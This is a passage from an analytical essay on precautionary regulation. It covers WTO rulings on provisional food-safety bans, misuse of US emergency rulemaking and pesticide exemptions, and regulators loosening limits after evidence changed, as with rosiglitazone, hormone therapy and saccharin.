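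With this reasoning, a panel can overlook a risk that the original assessment never covered. Greece had banned a type of oilseed rape partly because Greeks gather and eat wild plants that might acquire its resistance to herbicides. The EU's scientists replied that Greece had supplied no new information that would change their assessment, and the panel accepted this. Lang (2008) objects in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* that the panel should have checked whether the assessment had covered eating such plants. The evidence may be sufficient to assess one risk of a product but not another.

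### Beef hormones: when settled science becomes unsettled

In 1998, the European Communities (the EU's trade body at the time) lost a WTO case over their ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. They kept the ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated with extra duties. In 2003, the Communities made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional for the other five. They now argued that the evidence on those five was insufficient, even though international experts had assessed them all.

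One of their arguments concerned children. A 1994 study had used a test 100 times more sensitive than earlier ones and found much less natural oestradiol in children before puberty than scientists had assumed. A child with less natural hormone might be more sensitive to residues in meat. If meat adds 1 unit to a natural level of 100, the increase is 1 per cent, but if the natural level is really 10, it is 10 per cent. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

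The panel rejected the argument. Where an international standard existed, the panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge. It noted that the new test had not yet been validated and that the study covered only oestradiol, not the five hormones under the provisional ban.

The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) reversed this finding because the panel's test came close to requiring a scientific revolution. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment, even if the new evidence could not support a new assessment by itself. One of the panel's advisers had criticised the 1994 study but accepted that boys' oestradiol levels were lower than scientists had thought.

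The ruling also set limits on Article 5.7. Evidence is not insufficient just because more research is possible. A government needs some evidence that a risk may exist, and its measure must have a rational relationship to that evidence. It should also be able to name the gaps in the science and the steps it will take to fill them. In an emergency, the WTO judges those steps in light of the urgency.

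The Appellate Body did not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful. It considered the facts too disputed and the panel's analysis too flawed for it to rule, partly because two scientific advisers had ties to the international body whose assessments the Europeans were challenging. In 2009, the Europeans kept the ban and settled the dispute with the United States through a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle.

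### Korea's restrictions on Japanese seafood

South Korea restricted Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and required extra tests on other Japanese food that contained traces of caesium or iodine. Japan, which had its own limits on caesium in food, challenged the extra tests and the bans on 28 kinds of fishery product.

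The panel ruled mostly for Japan in 2018. It found that Korea's measures did not meet all the conditions of Article 5.7, discriminated against Japan and restricted trade more than necessary. It concluded that testing food for caesium alone would keep consumers' doses below 1 millisievert a year, the maximum Korea had specified.

The Appellate Body reversed these findings in April 2019. Korea had aimed to keep radioactivity in food at ordinary environmental levels, and to keep doses both as low as reasonably achievable and below 1 millisievert. The panel had in effect tested Japan's alternative only against the 1 millisievert limit. It had also compared contamination in the food itself without properly considering how conditions in Japan might contaminate food in future. The panel's findings on Article 5.7 had no legal effect, because Japan had made no claim under that article and the panel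 had therefore gone beyond its task.

Korea kept its restrictions, although the Appellate Body had not found that the science justified them. The case shows that a government can defend its measures more easily if it describes its aim partly in words. A panel can calculate whether an alternative measure would keep exposure below 1 millisievert, but if the aim is also to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", the government can argue that any alternative is too weak. This wording protects a country that sincerely wants very low exposure, but a country looking for an excuse to restrict imports could also use it.

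### China's ban on Japanese seafood

On 24 August 2023, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific. China, which had already banned food from ten Japanese prefectures after the 2011 accident, suspended imports of all Japanese seafood the same day. It cited the risk of radioactive contamination and invoked the SPS Agreement.

Much of the argument was about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that TEPCO's equipment cannot remove. The batch that TEPCO began releasing in October 2026 contained about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium in 7,800 tonnes of water, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre. Before release, TEPCO dilutes the water with seawater to less than 1,500 becquerels per litre,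 which required at least a 120-fold dilution for this batch. The World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000 becquerels per litre.

Japan relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had concluded in July 2023 that the discharge met international standards and would have a negligible radiological effect. Japan also pointed out that Chinese nuclear plants release more tritium. China replied that the Fukushima water was different because it had touched melted reactor fuel and could contain other radioactive substances, and objected that Japan had acted unilaterally. Some Japanese people also opposed the discharge. The national fisheries federation was still against it on its third anniversary, though the complaints reported in Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) were about lost markets,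 falling prices and inadequate government support.

The ban closed Japan's largest seafood export market. *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024* (2025), from Nippon.com, reports sales to China of ¥87.1 billion in 2022 and ¥6.1 billion in 2024, when only non-food products such as pearls and koi carp were still sold there. Japan's total seafood exports fell by ¥26.4 billion over the same period, so higher sales to other countries offset about two thirds of the loss.

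China would have had trouble showing that the evidence was insufficient in 2023, because the IAEA had already assessed the discharge. It could have argued, following the hormones ruling, that a country seeking greater protection may need different data. The breadth of the ban was harder to defend, since it covered fish caught hundreds of kilometres from Fukushima. But China later gathered information and reviewed the measure. In 2024 China and Japan agreed on long-term monitoring under the IAEA, and Chinese experts took part in sampling at the plant.

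China lifted part of the ban in June 2025. Its customs authority said neither international monitoring nor China's own sampling had found anything abnormal, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. Exporters would need a Japanese government certificate that their products had passed a radiation inspection, and imports from the ten prefectures remained banned.

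Japanese scallops briefly reached China again in early November 2025. On 7 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Chinese action against Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response if it threatened Japan's survival. Twelve days later, China signalled a renewed ban by telling Japan that its seafood import procedures were insufficient, according to The Straits Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026). Japanese media reported that China had also asked for more monitoring of the water. But a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said Japanese seafood would find no market in China anyway, because Takaichi's remarks had angered the public.

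Exports were still at a standstill in August 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *日媒：高市涉台答辩令日水产品对华出口继续受阻* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, quotes a Japanese official who called the root cause political. Japan is an interested party, but Kyodo also noted that Chinese media were covering the water less and Japan's defence policy more. Takaichi and China's president, Xi Jinping, shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 but held no bilateral talks.

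The original ban responded at least partly to a change in exposure, however small. The renewed halt is much harder to explain as a safety measure. China's own customs authority had reported nothing abnormal five months earlier, and neither of the technical reasons it gave Japan involved a new finding of contamination.

### Do the conditions penalise honest caution?

Prévost thinks the Appellate Body was right to require insufficient evidence rather than mere uncertainty. Some uncertainty remains about almost everything, so a looser test would let governments protect their own producers whenever a study left a question open. She thinks cautious governments still have options under the stricter test. They can use Article 5.7 if the research is unreliable or inconclusive, and if respected scientists disagree, they can base a permanent measure on the minority view.

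Lang worries that a government facing a poorly studied hazard could have too little evidence to justify a permanent measure and too much to justify a provisional one. In the hormones case, the panel found the permanent ban on oestradiol unlawful partly because the evidence was too weak to show that the residues caused harm. It then rejected the provisional ban on the other hormones because the Europeans had not shown that the evidence was insufficient.

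The Appellate Body's decision later in 2008 answered part of this criticism. Lang had proposed that new evidence should count if it gave a regulator good reason to doubt the earlier assessment, and the new test is close to that. It is less clear what a government can do if it loses confidence in an old assessment without new evidence, for instance because critics notice an unjustified assumption. Lang would let it act if it explained its doubts openly and rationally. Panels have been unsympathetic to what they call "theoretical uncertainty", the possibility of harm that science can never completely rule out.

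Lang also objects to the penalty for neglecting research. Suppose a government bans a food for good reason but never pays for the study it promised. Under the 1999 ruling, the ban loses the protection of Article 5.7, although the food is no safer than before. The government must then justify the ban with a risk assessment, which may be impossible because the evidence is still insufficient. Lang would treat the missing research as a separate violation and order the government to do the research while the ban stays in place. He thinks the article's wording also supports this approach, because it grants the right to act in one sentence and imposes the duty to investigate in the next.

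The United States had argued in the fruit case that this reading would let countries keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang replies that the first two conditions would still prevent abuse, and that the WTO could supervise the research more closely. But a government whose farmers benefit from a ban has an incentive to delay the research, because the first condition is met as long as the evidence is insufficient. As with other interim limits, a deadline for the promised study would reduce this incentive, and the ban would need to lose its protection only if the government missed the deadline without good reason. A poor country might need help to pay for the study.

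In the apples case, the panel's experts thought it very unlikely that the fruit would spread fire blight, but they were uncomfortable with removing all of Japan's precautions at once. The Appellate Body held that the panel could decide how much weight to give their caution. Prévost criticises this approach. She argues that panels should lean towards reliable evidence of danger when in doubt, partly because a government that sincerely fears a hazard will be reluctant to obey a ruling that dismisses it. Japan made only small changes after losing, and dropped most of its requirements only after a second panel had ruled against it and it had held further talks with the United States.

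### What a ruling is worth without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody can hear it. The panel's report does not become binding while the appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

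Since 2020, some members, including the European Union and China, have avoided this problem by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. Because Japan joined the agreement in 2023, it could obtain a final ruling against China over seafood. The United States has not joined, so a country that challenges an American ban could win before a panel without getting an enforceable ruling.

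Enforcement was limited even when the Appellate Body was working. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $116.8 million a year over the hormones ban, and the Europeans accepted the retaliation rather than lift the ban. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so exporters receive nothing for sales they lost before the ruling. Japan's case against Korea took almost four years from the first formal request to the final appeal, while China's original blanket ban lasted 22 months. A government that wants to use a food ban for short-term political pressure can therefore lift it before the WTO rules.

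Article 5.7 still has some use without a binding ruling. Members must notify the WTO of new food safety measures, and other governments can question those measures in its SPS committee. They can use the four conditions to ask for specifics, such as the evidence behind the ban, the research under way and the date of the next review. An informal halt is harder to question, because the importing government may stop processing the paperwork without publishing a measure. The modified crops panel did find that the EU had imposed a general moratorium without any written law, but the panel had years of stalled applications to examine.

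## Keeping emergency powers from being abused

An official with emergency powers can restrict what people do before hearing from them. There are four main ways to abuse this freedom:

- declaring an emergency when there is none, to avoid consultation
- using an emergency power for some other purpose
- renewing a temporary measure without end
- loosening protection through a procedure meant for urgent dangers

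Abuse need not be deliberate. An agency may keep renewing an order simply because nobody has found time to write its replacement.

### The legal test for good cause

An American agency that skips notice and comment, as the FAA did when it grounded the MD-11, must show good cause. Agencies often claim that consultation would be both impracticable and contrary to the public interest, and courts rarely distinguish between the two. The third ground, that consultation is unnecessary, covers routine changes of little interest to the public and changes where the agency has no choice.

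In cases about safety, judges generally want evidence that delay would cause a particular harm, and they expect the agency to have acted quickly. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases involving the FAA. The agency won the case over its safety rules for helicopters in Hawaii, where there had been seven fatal accidents in nine months. It lost the other, in which it had taken two years to issue what it called emergency rules. The Department of Homeland Security twice lost after claiming that advance notice of new asylum rules would cause a rush to the border, because it had too little evidence for the prediction.

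Courts have disagreed about how much to defer to an agency's claim of good cause. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* probably settles this. Under that decision, judges decide for themselves what the law means but accept an agency's factual findings if they are reasonable.

### How often agencies skip consultation

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers the 1,177 major rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, or 11 per cent, without a prior proposal, as interim or direct final rules. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency normally invites comments afterwards. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects.

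GAO's earlier figure, for 2003 to 2010, was 35 per cent, but that included other kinds of final rule. Interim final rules alone fell from about 15 per cent of major rules to about 10 per cent.

Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules in the later period. They issued 69 of the 128 interim and direct final rules in 2020 and 2021, mostly in response to the pandemic, and no more than ten in any other year. This suggests that agencies usually reserve these faster procedures for emergencies, although GAO did not assess whether each claim of good cause was justified.

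Agencies now almost always ask for comments after issuing an interim rule, but often don't respond to them. In a sample of 123 major rules from the earlier period, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies had requested comments on 77 and did not respond to the comments on 26 of those. One of the 26, which defined "pre-existing condition" for health insurance, drew 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

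In the later period, agencies requested comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules but never followed 64 of them with a final rule. Some probably didn't need one, since 30 of the 116 dealt with pandemic loans to small businesses. But an interim rule binds people until the agency replaces it, so a hurried rule can become permanent because the agency never revisits it.

### Emergency standards for workplaces

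OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has a separate power under a 1970 law to issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication and serves as the proposal for a permanent rule, which OSHA is supposed to adopt within six months.

In November 1983, OSHA used this power to cut the limit for asbestos from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air to 0.5. It estimated that six more months at the old limit would eventually kill about 80 workers. A federal appeals court struck down the standard in March 1984. The court doubted the estimate, which converted the risks of a working lifetime into deaths from six months' exposure. It also thought OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules, including those on respirators.

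OSHA adopted a permanent limit of 0.2 fibres in June 1986, 27 months after the ruling. At OSHA's estimated rate, exposure during those months would eventually cause about 360 deaths. That figure is no more reliable than the estimate the court rejected, but the permanent limit was stricter than the emergency one.

The vaccine-or-test rule of November 2021 was much broader. It required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that staff either were vaccinated against COVID-19 or wore masks and took weekly tests. It covered about 84 million people, and OSHA expected it to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. An appeals court blocked the rule the day after OSHA published it. A second court let it proceed, but the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 by six votes to three.

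The majority held that Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, whereas people could catch COVID-19 almost anywhere. The three dissenters replied that many people cannot avoid sharing indoor air at work, and that the law does not exclude a danger just because it also exists elsewhere. On the same day, the court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal funding. The department that issued this rule had also skipped notice and comment, but the rule protected patients in programmes the department ran.

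### Has strict review made the workplace power unusable?

According to an appeals court in 2021, OSHA had issued ten emergency standards in 50 years. Opponents had challenged six of them, and only one of those six survived. After the asbestos ruling, OSHA did not issue another until 2021. GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA found it difficult to compile the evidence the law required.

The emergency power has worked when the evidence was new and the victims were easy to identify. In January 1974, a chemical company reported that workers who handled vinyl chloride had died of a very rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the limit from 500 parts per million to 50 in April and adopted a permanent limit of 1 part per million in October. Nobody challenged the emergency standard. By contrast, OSHA had already regulated asbestos and benzene for years and was relying on better estimates of a familiar danger.

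Judges may reasonably ask why a danger that an agency has long known about has suddenly become an emergency. A test that penalises delay deters agencies from inventing emergencies. But a worker faces the same risk whether the agency discovered it last week or ignored it for a decade, so the test can also leave people unprotected because an agency was slow.

Fear of losing in court may have discouraged OSHA from acting even on new hazards. In 2007, it refused a union request for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease in popcorn factory workers. OSHA may have had other reasons to refuse, so court rulings may not fully explain why it rarely used its emergency power.

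The six-month term has caused problems too. In June 2021, OSHA issued a COVID-19 standard for healthcare workers, requiring measures such as masks and ventilation. It withdrew most of the standard in December, as the omicron variant was spreading, because it could not finish a permanent rule in time. It abandoned the permanent rule in January 2025.

### Title 42: a health power used at the border

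In March 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the entry of migrants who arrived from Canada or Mexico without valid travel documents. It relied on a 1944 law, part of Title 42 of the US Code, meant to keep out disease. Border agents could then expel people quickly, usually without letting them apply for asylum. They carried out about 2.8 million expulsions, including repeated expulsions of the same people, before the order ended in May 2023.

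The CDC said it aimed to stop the virus spreading in crowded border stations, where it could infect migrants and staff and add to the burden on local hospitals. Critics pointed out that citizens, lorry drivers and travellers with visas could still cross, although they could carry the virus just as easily. The government answered that border agents did not have to hold those travellers in the stations.

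Evidence from inside the government is harder to rebut. The Associated Press reported in October 2020 that CDC experts had seen no valid public health reason for the order, and that Vice-President Mike Pence had told the agency's director to issue it anyway. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-in-command, later told congressional investigators that most of the evidence at the time did not support the order. The New York Times reported that Stephen Miller, the president's adviser on immigration, had looked for ways to use health powers at the border before the pandemic.

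These accounts are strong evidence that controlling immigration was at least part of the purpose. The order may still have had some health benefit, especially before vaccines existed. But expulsion carried no legal penalty, so many people tried to cross again. Among people caught at the border, the share caught more than once in a year rose from 7 per cent in 2019 to 27 per cent in 2021, which made it harder to prevent crowding at border stations.

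The order was also hard to end. The Biden administration kept it, and the CDC did not announce until April 2022 that it was no longer necessary. A federal judge in Louisiana then stopped the CDC from ending it because the agency had not used notice and comment, so a safeguard against hasty rules prolonged an emergency order that the agency no longer wanted.

Another judge ruled in November 2022 that the order itself was unlawful, but the Supreme Court kept it in place while several states tried to defend it. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order ended when the government's declaration of a public health emergency expired.

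### Banned pesticides and yearly emergencies

In 2018, the European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, because of the danger to bees. Farmers had been sowing seeds coated with them to protect crops such as sugar beet. EU law lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means can contain a danger to crops. Several governments used this exception to keep allowing the coated seeds.

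The 120-day limit did little to restrict emergency authorisations, because a whole crop can be sown in that time and a government could issue a new authorisation for the next spring. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids.

Some of the danger was real. Aphids spread viruses that turn beet leaves yellow, and in 2020 France lost nearly a third of its normal sugar beet yield. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 emergency authorisations for sugar beet from 2020 and 2021 and found all of them justified, because farmers had no adequate alternative. But governments knew that aphids would return. By the third or fourth spring, they were using an emergency procedure to handle a lasting disagreement about the ban.

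Two environmental groups and a beekeeper challenged six emergency authorisations that Belgium had issued in the autumn of 2018. On 19 January 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot use the emergency exception to allow treated seeds that EU legislation expressly bans. Within days, France dropped its plan to authorise them for another year. The ruling applies to genuine emergencies as well as abuses, so a government that believes its farmers cannot manage without the seeds now has to persuade the EU to change the ban.

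### Good cause as a way to loosen rules

In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, using the good-cause exception to skip notice and comment. The White House argued that public comment is unnecessary when a rule is unlawful, because the agency should stop enforcing it regardless of public opinion.

That argument is strongest when a court has already struck down the rule. But an agency may be wrong about the law, and it may be able to correct a rule without repealing all of it. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the agency should consult the public on both points. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that the question of whether a rule is defective is worth public comment. In 2026, however, the same court excused an agency from fully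 explaining its change of position because the judges agreed that the law left it no choice. An agency might use that decision to defend a repeal without public comment when the law is clear.

Few agencies had used the White House's theory by August 2026. Courts had not settled whether it was valid, but they had rejected some similar shortcuts. In December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that a presidential instruction was not enough reason for agencies to stop approving wind farms. Another judge struck down much of a 2026 immigration appeals rule that the government had wrongly described as a matter of internal procedure and foreign affairs. The government has appealed.

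The previous administration had also avoided consultation, but to tighten rules. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that had challenged a Biden-era direct final rule on cooking appliances.

Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31 per cent of final rules from 20 January to 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. That share is not unusually high compared with 2003 to 2010, when it was 35 per cent for major rules and 44 per cent for others. Agencies have also been claiming good cause to relax limits, which is stronger evidence of misuse.

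In July 2025, for example, EPA postponed several limits on hazardous air pollution from steel mills until April 2027. It claimed good cause because some deadlines were close and it believed mills could not meet them. Environmental groups sued, but a court refused in October to suspend the extension during the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Lose Bid to Halt Deadline Extension for Steel Rule* (2025). After considering comments, EPA adopted a final rule in December with the same deadlines.

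The court dismissed the good-cause claim as moot in July 2026. Judge Rao (2026) wrote in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that striking down the interim rule would achieve nothing once EPA had followed the proper procedure. The mills therefore had five months of relief under the interim rule, and no court would decide whether that rule was legal.

The extension may have been reasonable. The court upheld the later deadlines because EPA had found technical errors in the original limits. One limit on smoke from furnace valves was based on data from openings that operators planned at least two hours ahead, though it also applied to openings they had almost no warning of. But an agency with a weaker case could use the same timing to avoid a ruling. In 2012, the same court rejected EPA's claim of good cause for relieving a manufacturer of a compliance burden, because nearly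 every regulated company could claim some economic hardship.

### What each safeguard prevented

Written findings let judges reject weak claims, such as OSHA's estimate for asbestos and the predicted rush to the border, but they were much less useful for detecting a hidden purpose. The CDC's order gave a plausible account of crowded border stations, and the evidence of other motives came from leaks and later testimony. If agencies had been required to publish their own scientists' advice, the disagreement within the CDC would have become public sooner.

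A narrower scope would have helped OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule, because the Supreme Court indicated that the agency could regulate workplaces where COVID-19 posed a special danger. Britain, by then outside the EU, prevented an unnecessary use of neonicotinoids in 2021 by letting farmers sow treated beet seed only if a forecast put virus infection at 9 per cent or more. The forecast was just over 8 per cent, so they could not sow it.

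Expiry dates worked only when the holder of the power could not easily extend them. The CDC's first order lasted 30 days. The agency extended it once, then in May 2020 replaced the end date with a promise of regular reviews. OSHA could not remove the time limit on its healthcare standard, which kept the emergency rule from continuing indefinitely but left workers without its protection.

Inviting comments after a rule takes effect obliges an agency to explain itself only if it later issues a final rule. Seidenfeld (2023) warns that even then, the result may be worse than if the agency had consulted first. In the steel case, later comments gave EPA a chance to correct its reasoning, but they also helped it avoid a ruling on whether it should have consulted earlier.

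Courts prevented the most abuse, but only when they acted quickly. They stopped the vaccine rule within a day, while the challenge to Belgium's pesticide authorisations took more than four years. However, a hasty injunction can block a measure that people urgently need. Review by an expert body can help avoid this, as when the European Food Safety Authority checked whether farmers had alternatives to the pesticides.

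The most direct way to prevent endless emergencies is to ban governments from renewing an emergency measure unchanged. In February 2020, after scientific reviews, the European Commission prohibited Romania and Lithuania from repeating certain emergency authorisations for neonicotinoids. Such a ban needs an exception for new evidence, since a danger can persist through no fault of the government.

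Any safeguard against abuse also has to cover other legal routes to the same result. In July 2025, EPA claimed good cause to delay pollution limits for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. It withdrew the delay that autumn after concluding that companies would not have significant immediate difficulty complying. In November, President Trump used a different law to exempt all coke ovens from the limits for two years, saying the deadlines were impossible to meet. In August 2026, the exemption was still in force and environmental groups were challenging it in court.

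## Loosening a limit when the hazard proves smaller than feared

Once a limit is tight, few people are exposed to more than it allows, so if nobody gets hurt, the limit may be preventing harm or it may never have been needed.

Suppose 20 workers in an industry would get a certain cancer each year anyway, and a chemical causes 10 more cases. A new limit then cuts exposure to a tenth, which leaves one extra case a year if harm is proportional to exposure. Before the cut, about one year of records would have shown an excess too large to be chance. Afterwards it would take about 77 years, because one extra case is small compared with the ordinary variation from year to year, and the records would look almost the same if the chemical were harmless.

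Regulators therefore need evidence from people or places that the limit did not affect. Studies of workers exposed before the limit can show the effects of higher doses, as studies of Ohio rubber workers did for benzene, but employers may have kept poor exposure records. Regulators can also look at countries with a looser limit, although these usually differ in other ways too. Randomised trials remove most of those differences, but researchers can ethically run them only if the exposure might benefit the participants, as a medicine might. Knowing how the hazard causes harm helps if it shows that the harm cannot happen in people, or happens only at doses nobody receives.

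### Rosiglitazone: re-examining an old trial

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In May 2007, the New England Journal of Medicine published an analysis by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski that pooled 42 trials and found more heart attacks among patients on the drug. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attacks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for deaths from cardiovascular causes (0.98 to 2.74).

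The trials had recorded only 158 heart attacks in total, so the result depended on how the analysts combined the trials. George Diamond and colleagues showed in the Annals of Internal Medicine that other reasonable methods gave smaller increases, which could have been due to chance. The FDA added a boxed warning about heart attacks in November 2007.

GlaxoSmithKline was already running a trial called RECORD, whose results came out in 2009. Its 4,447 patients added either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to their treatment, and researchers followed them for an average of five and a half years. In the rosiglitazone group, 321 people went to hospital or died because of cardiovascular disease, compared with 323 in the other group. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). Heart failure, a known side effect, was twice as common on rosiglitazone. But doctors and patients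 knew which drug each patient was taking, and an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reported that the trial's handling of some cases favoured rosiglitazone.

In July 2010, 12 of the 33 members of an FDA advisory panel voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, 10 to restrict it and 7 to strengthen its warnings. On 23 September, the FDA limited the drug to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending it the same day. The FDA also ordered GlaxoSmithKline to have independent experts re-examine the RECORD trial.

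A team at Duke University reviewed the patients' records and classified the events again. It found a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis. The ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). In June 2013, 20 of 26 advisers voted to relax or remove the restrictions. The FDA lifted most of them that November and ended the drug's special safety programme in 2015.

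The re-examination answered the charge that biased classification had produced RECORD's result, but the trial was still too small to settle the risk of heart attacks. Its confidence interval for heart attacks included the 43 per cent increase in odds that Nissen and Wolski had reported. In 2008, the FDA had told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the upper limit for cardiovascular events combined was below 1.3. Rosiglitazone met that standard with an upper limit of 1.17, but its upper limit for heart attacks alone was 1.59. Joshua Wallach and colleagues later analysed individual patients' data in the BMJ (2020) and put the odds ratio for heart attacks at 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51). The added risk is probably smaller than the 2007 estimate and may be zero, though nobody has shown that it is.

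### Why Europe did not follow

The European suspension never ended, mainly because lifting it required GlaxoSmithKline to produce convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. RECORD could suggest that the average risk was small without identifying such a group. The company also had little reason to pay for another trial, because the drug's sales had collapsed and its patents were running out.

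The FDA had ordered the study that could justify loosening its restriction, so it had to consider the result. It had also kept the drug available to some patients, whereas the European regulators already advised against using it in people with heart disease and could not think of further restrictions that would make it safe enough. Both positions were defensible in 2010, when patients could take a similar drug, pioglitazone, instead. The European condition protected patients from the drug's hasty return, but it left a company with little to gain to decide whether to reopen the question.

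### Hormone therapy: a warning that covered too many women

Menopausal hormone therapy relieves symptoms such as hot flushes. By the 1990s, many doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease, and the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, tested that use. One of its trials gave oestrogen with a progestogen, or a placebo, to 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The researchers stopped it in July 2002, after about five years:

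| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Change per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |

In 2003 the FDA required boxed warnings on all menopausal oestrogen products, including low-dose vaginal creams and tablets, which the trial had not tested and which release little oestrogen into the blood. The agency later added a warning about dementia, based on a study of women aged 65 and over. Use of hormone therapy among postmenopausal American women fell from about 27 per cent in 1999 to 5 per cent in 2020.

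The average participant was 63, more than ten years older than most women are when they begin treatment for hot flushes. In 2007, Jacques Rossouw and colleagues reanalysed this trial together with one of oestrogen alone. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) among women less than ten years past menopause and 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) among those at least 20 years past it. The relative risk of stroke did not clearly depend on age. The 2002 results were sound for the women tested, but the warning extended them to younger women, who had a different balance of benefit and risk.

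Suppose that 20 in 10,000 recently menopausal women would develop heart disease each year. At the interval's upper limit of 1.16, there would be about three extra cases, a risk that a woman with severe symptoms might well accept. The same data do not show that hormones prevent heart disease, because the interval also includes no effect.

On 10 November 2025, the FDA announced it would ask companies to remove the boxed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. Many gynaecologists welcomed the removal of the box from vaginal products, which they had requested for years.

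Critics objected more to how the agency had reached the rest. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had convened a dozen experts in July instead of a formal advisory committee, which would have had to follow stricter rules on public notice and conflicts of interest. Critics complained that he had chosen mostly people who already favoured hormone therapy, some with ties to companies that sold it. The FDA did take written comments after the meeting. Officials also promoted large benefits for the heart and brain, relying mainly on observational studies, in which healthier women may have been more likely to take hormones. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert body, had recommended in 2022 against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease.

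The evidence for removing breast cancer from the box differs by product. After about 20 years of follow-up, breast cancer was more common than with placebo among women who had taken the combined therapy (hazard ratio 1.28, 1.13 to 1.45) and less common among those who had taken oestrogen alone (0.78, 0.65 to 0.93). A formal committee could have voted on the vaginal, oestrogen-only and combined products separately.

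### Saccharin: a mechanism that people do not share

In 1977, a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats that had eaten large amounts of saccharin, an artificial sweetener. American law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose, so the FDA proposed banning it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and the public protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

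Evidence from people soon suggested that the risk was small or absent. In 1980, researchers at the National Cancer Institute compared about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with about 5,800 other people and found no overall link between sweeteners and the disease. The study could not rule out a slight increase in risk, or cancers that might appear later.

Research on how saccharin causes tumours in rats settled most of the remaining doubt. In male rats, high doses of sodium saccharin combine with minerals and protein in the urine to form tiny crystals. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and the cells that divide to repair it sometimes become cancerous. Human urine has a different composition and contains much less protein, so the crystals do not form. Monkeys that received saccharin for up to 23 years did not develop bladder tumours either.

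In 1997, outside advisers to the National Toxicology Program voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the government's list of suspected carcinogens. The program removed it in May 2000, and Congress repealed the warning label that December, after 23 years. The false alarm did little harm because people could keep buying the sweetener.

### Radiation rules: a loosening begun by presidential order

In those cases, new data or analysis came before the decision to loosen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead started from Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, in which President Trump told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of cancer risk and ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Trump declared that both lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, and directed the agency to consider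 fixed thresholds instead.

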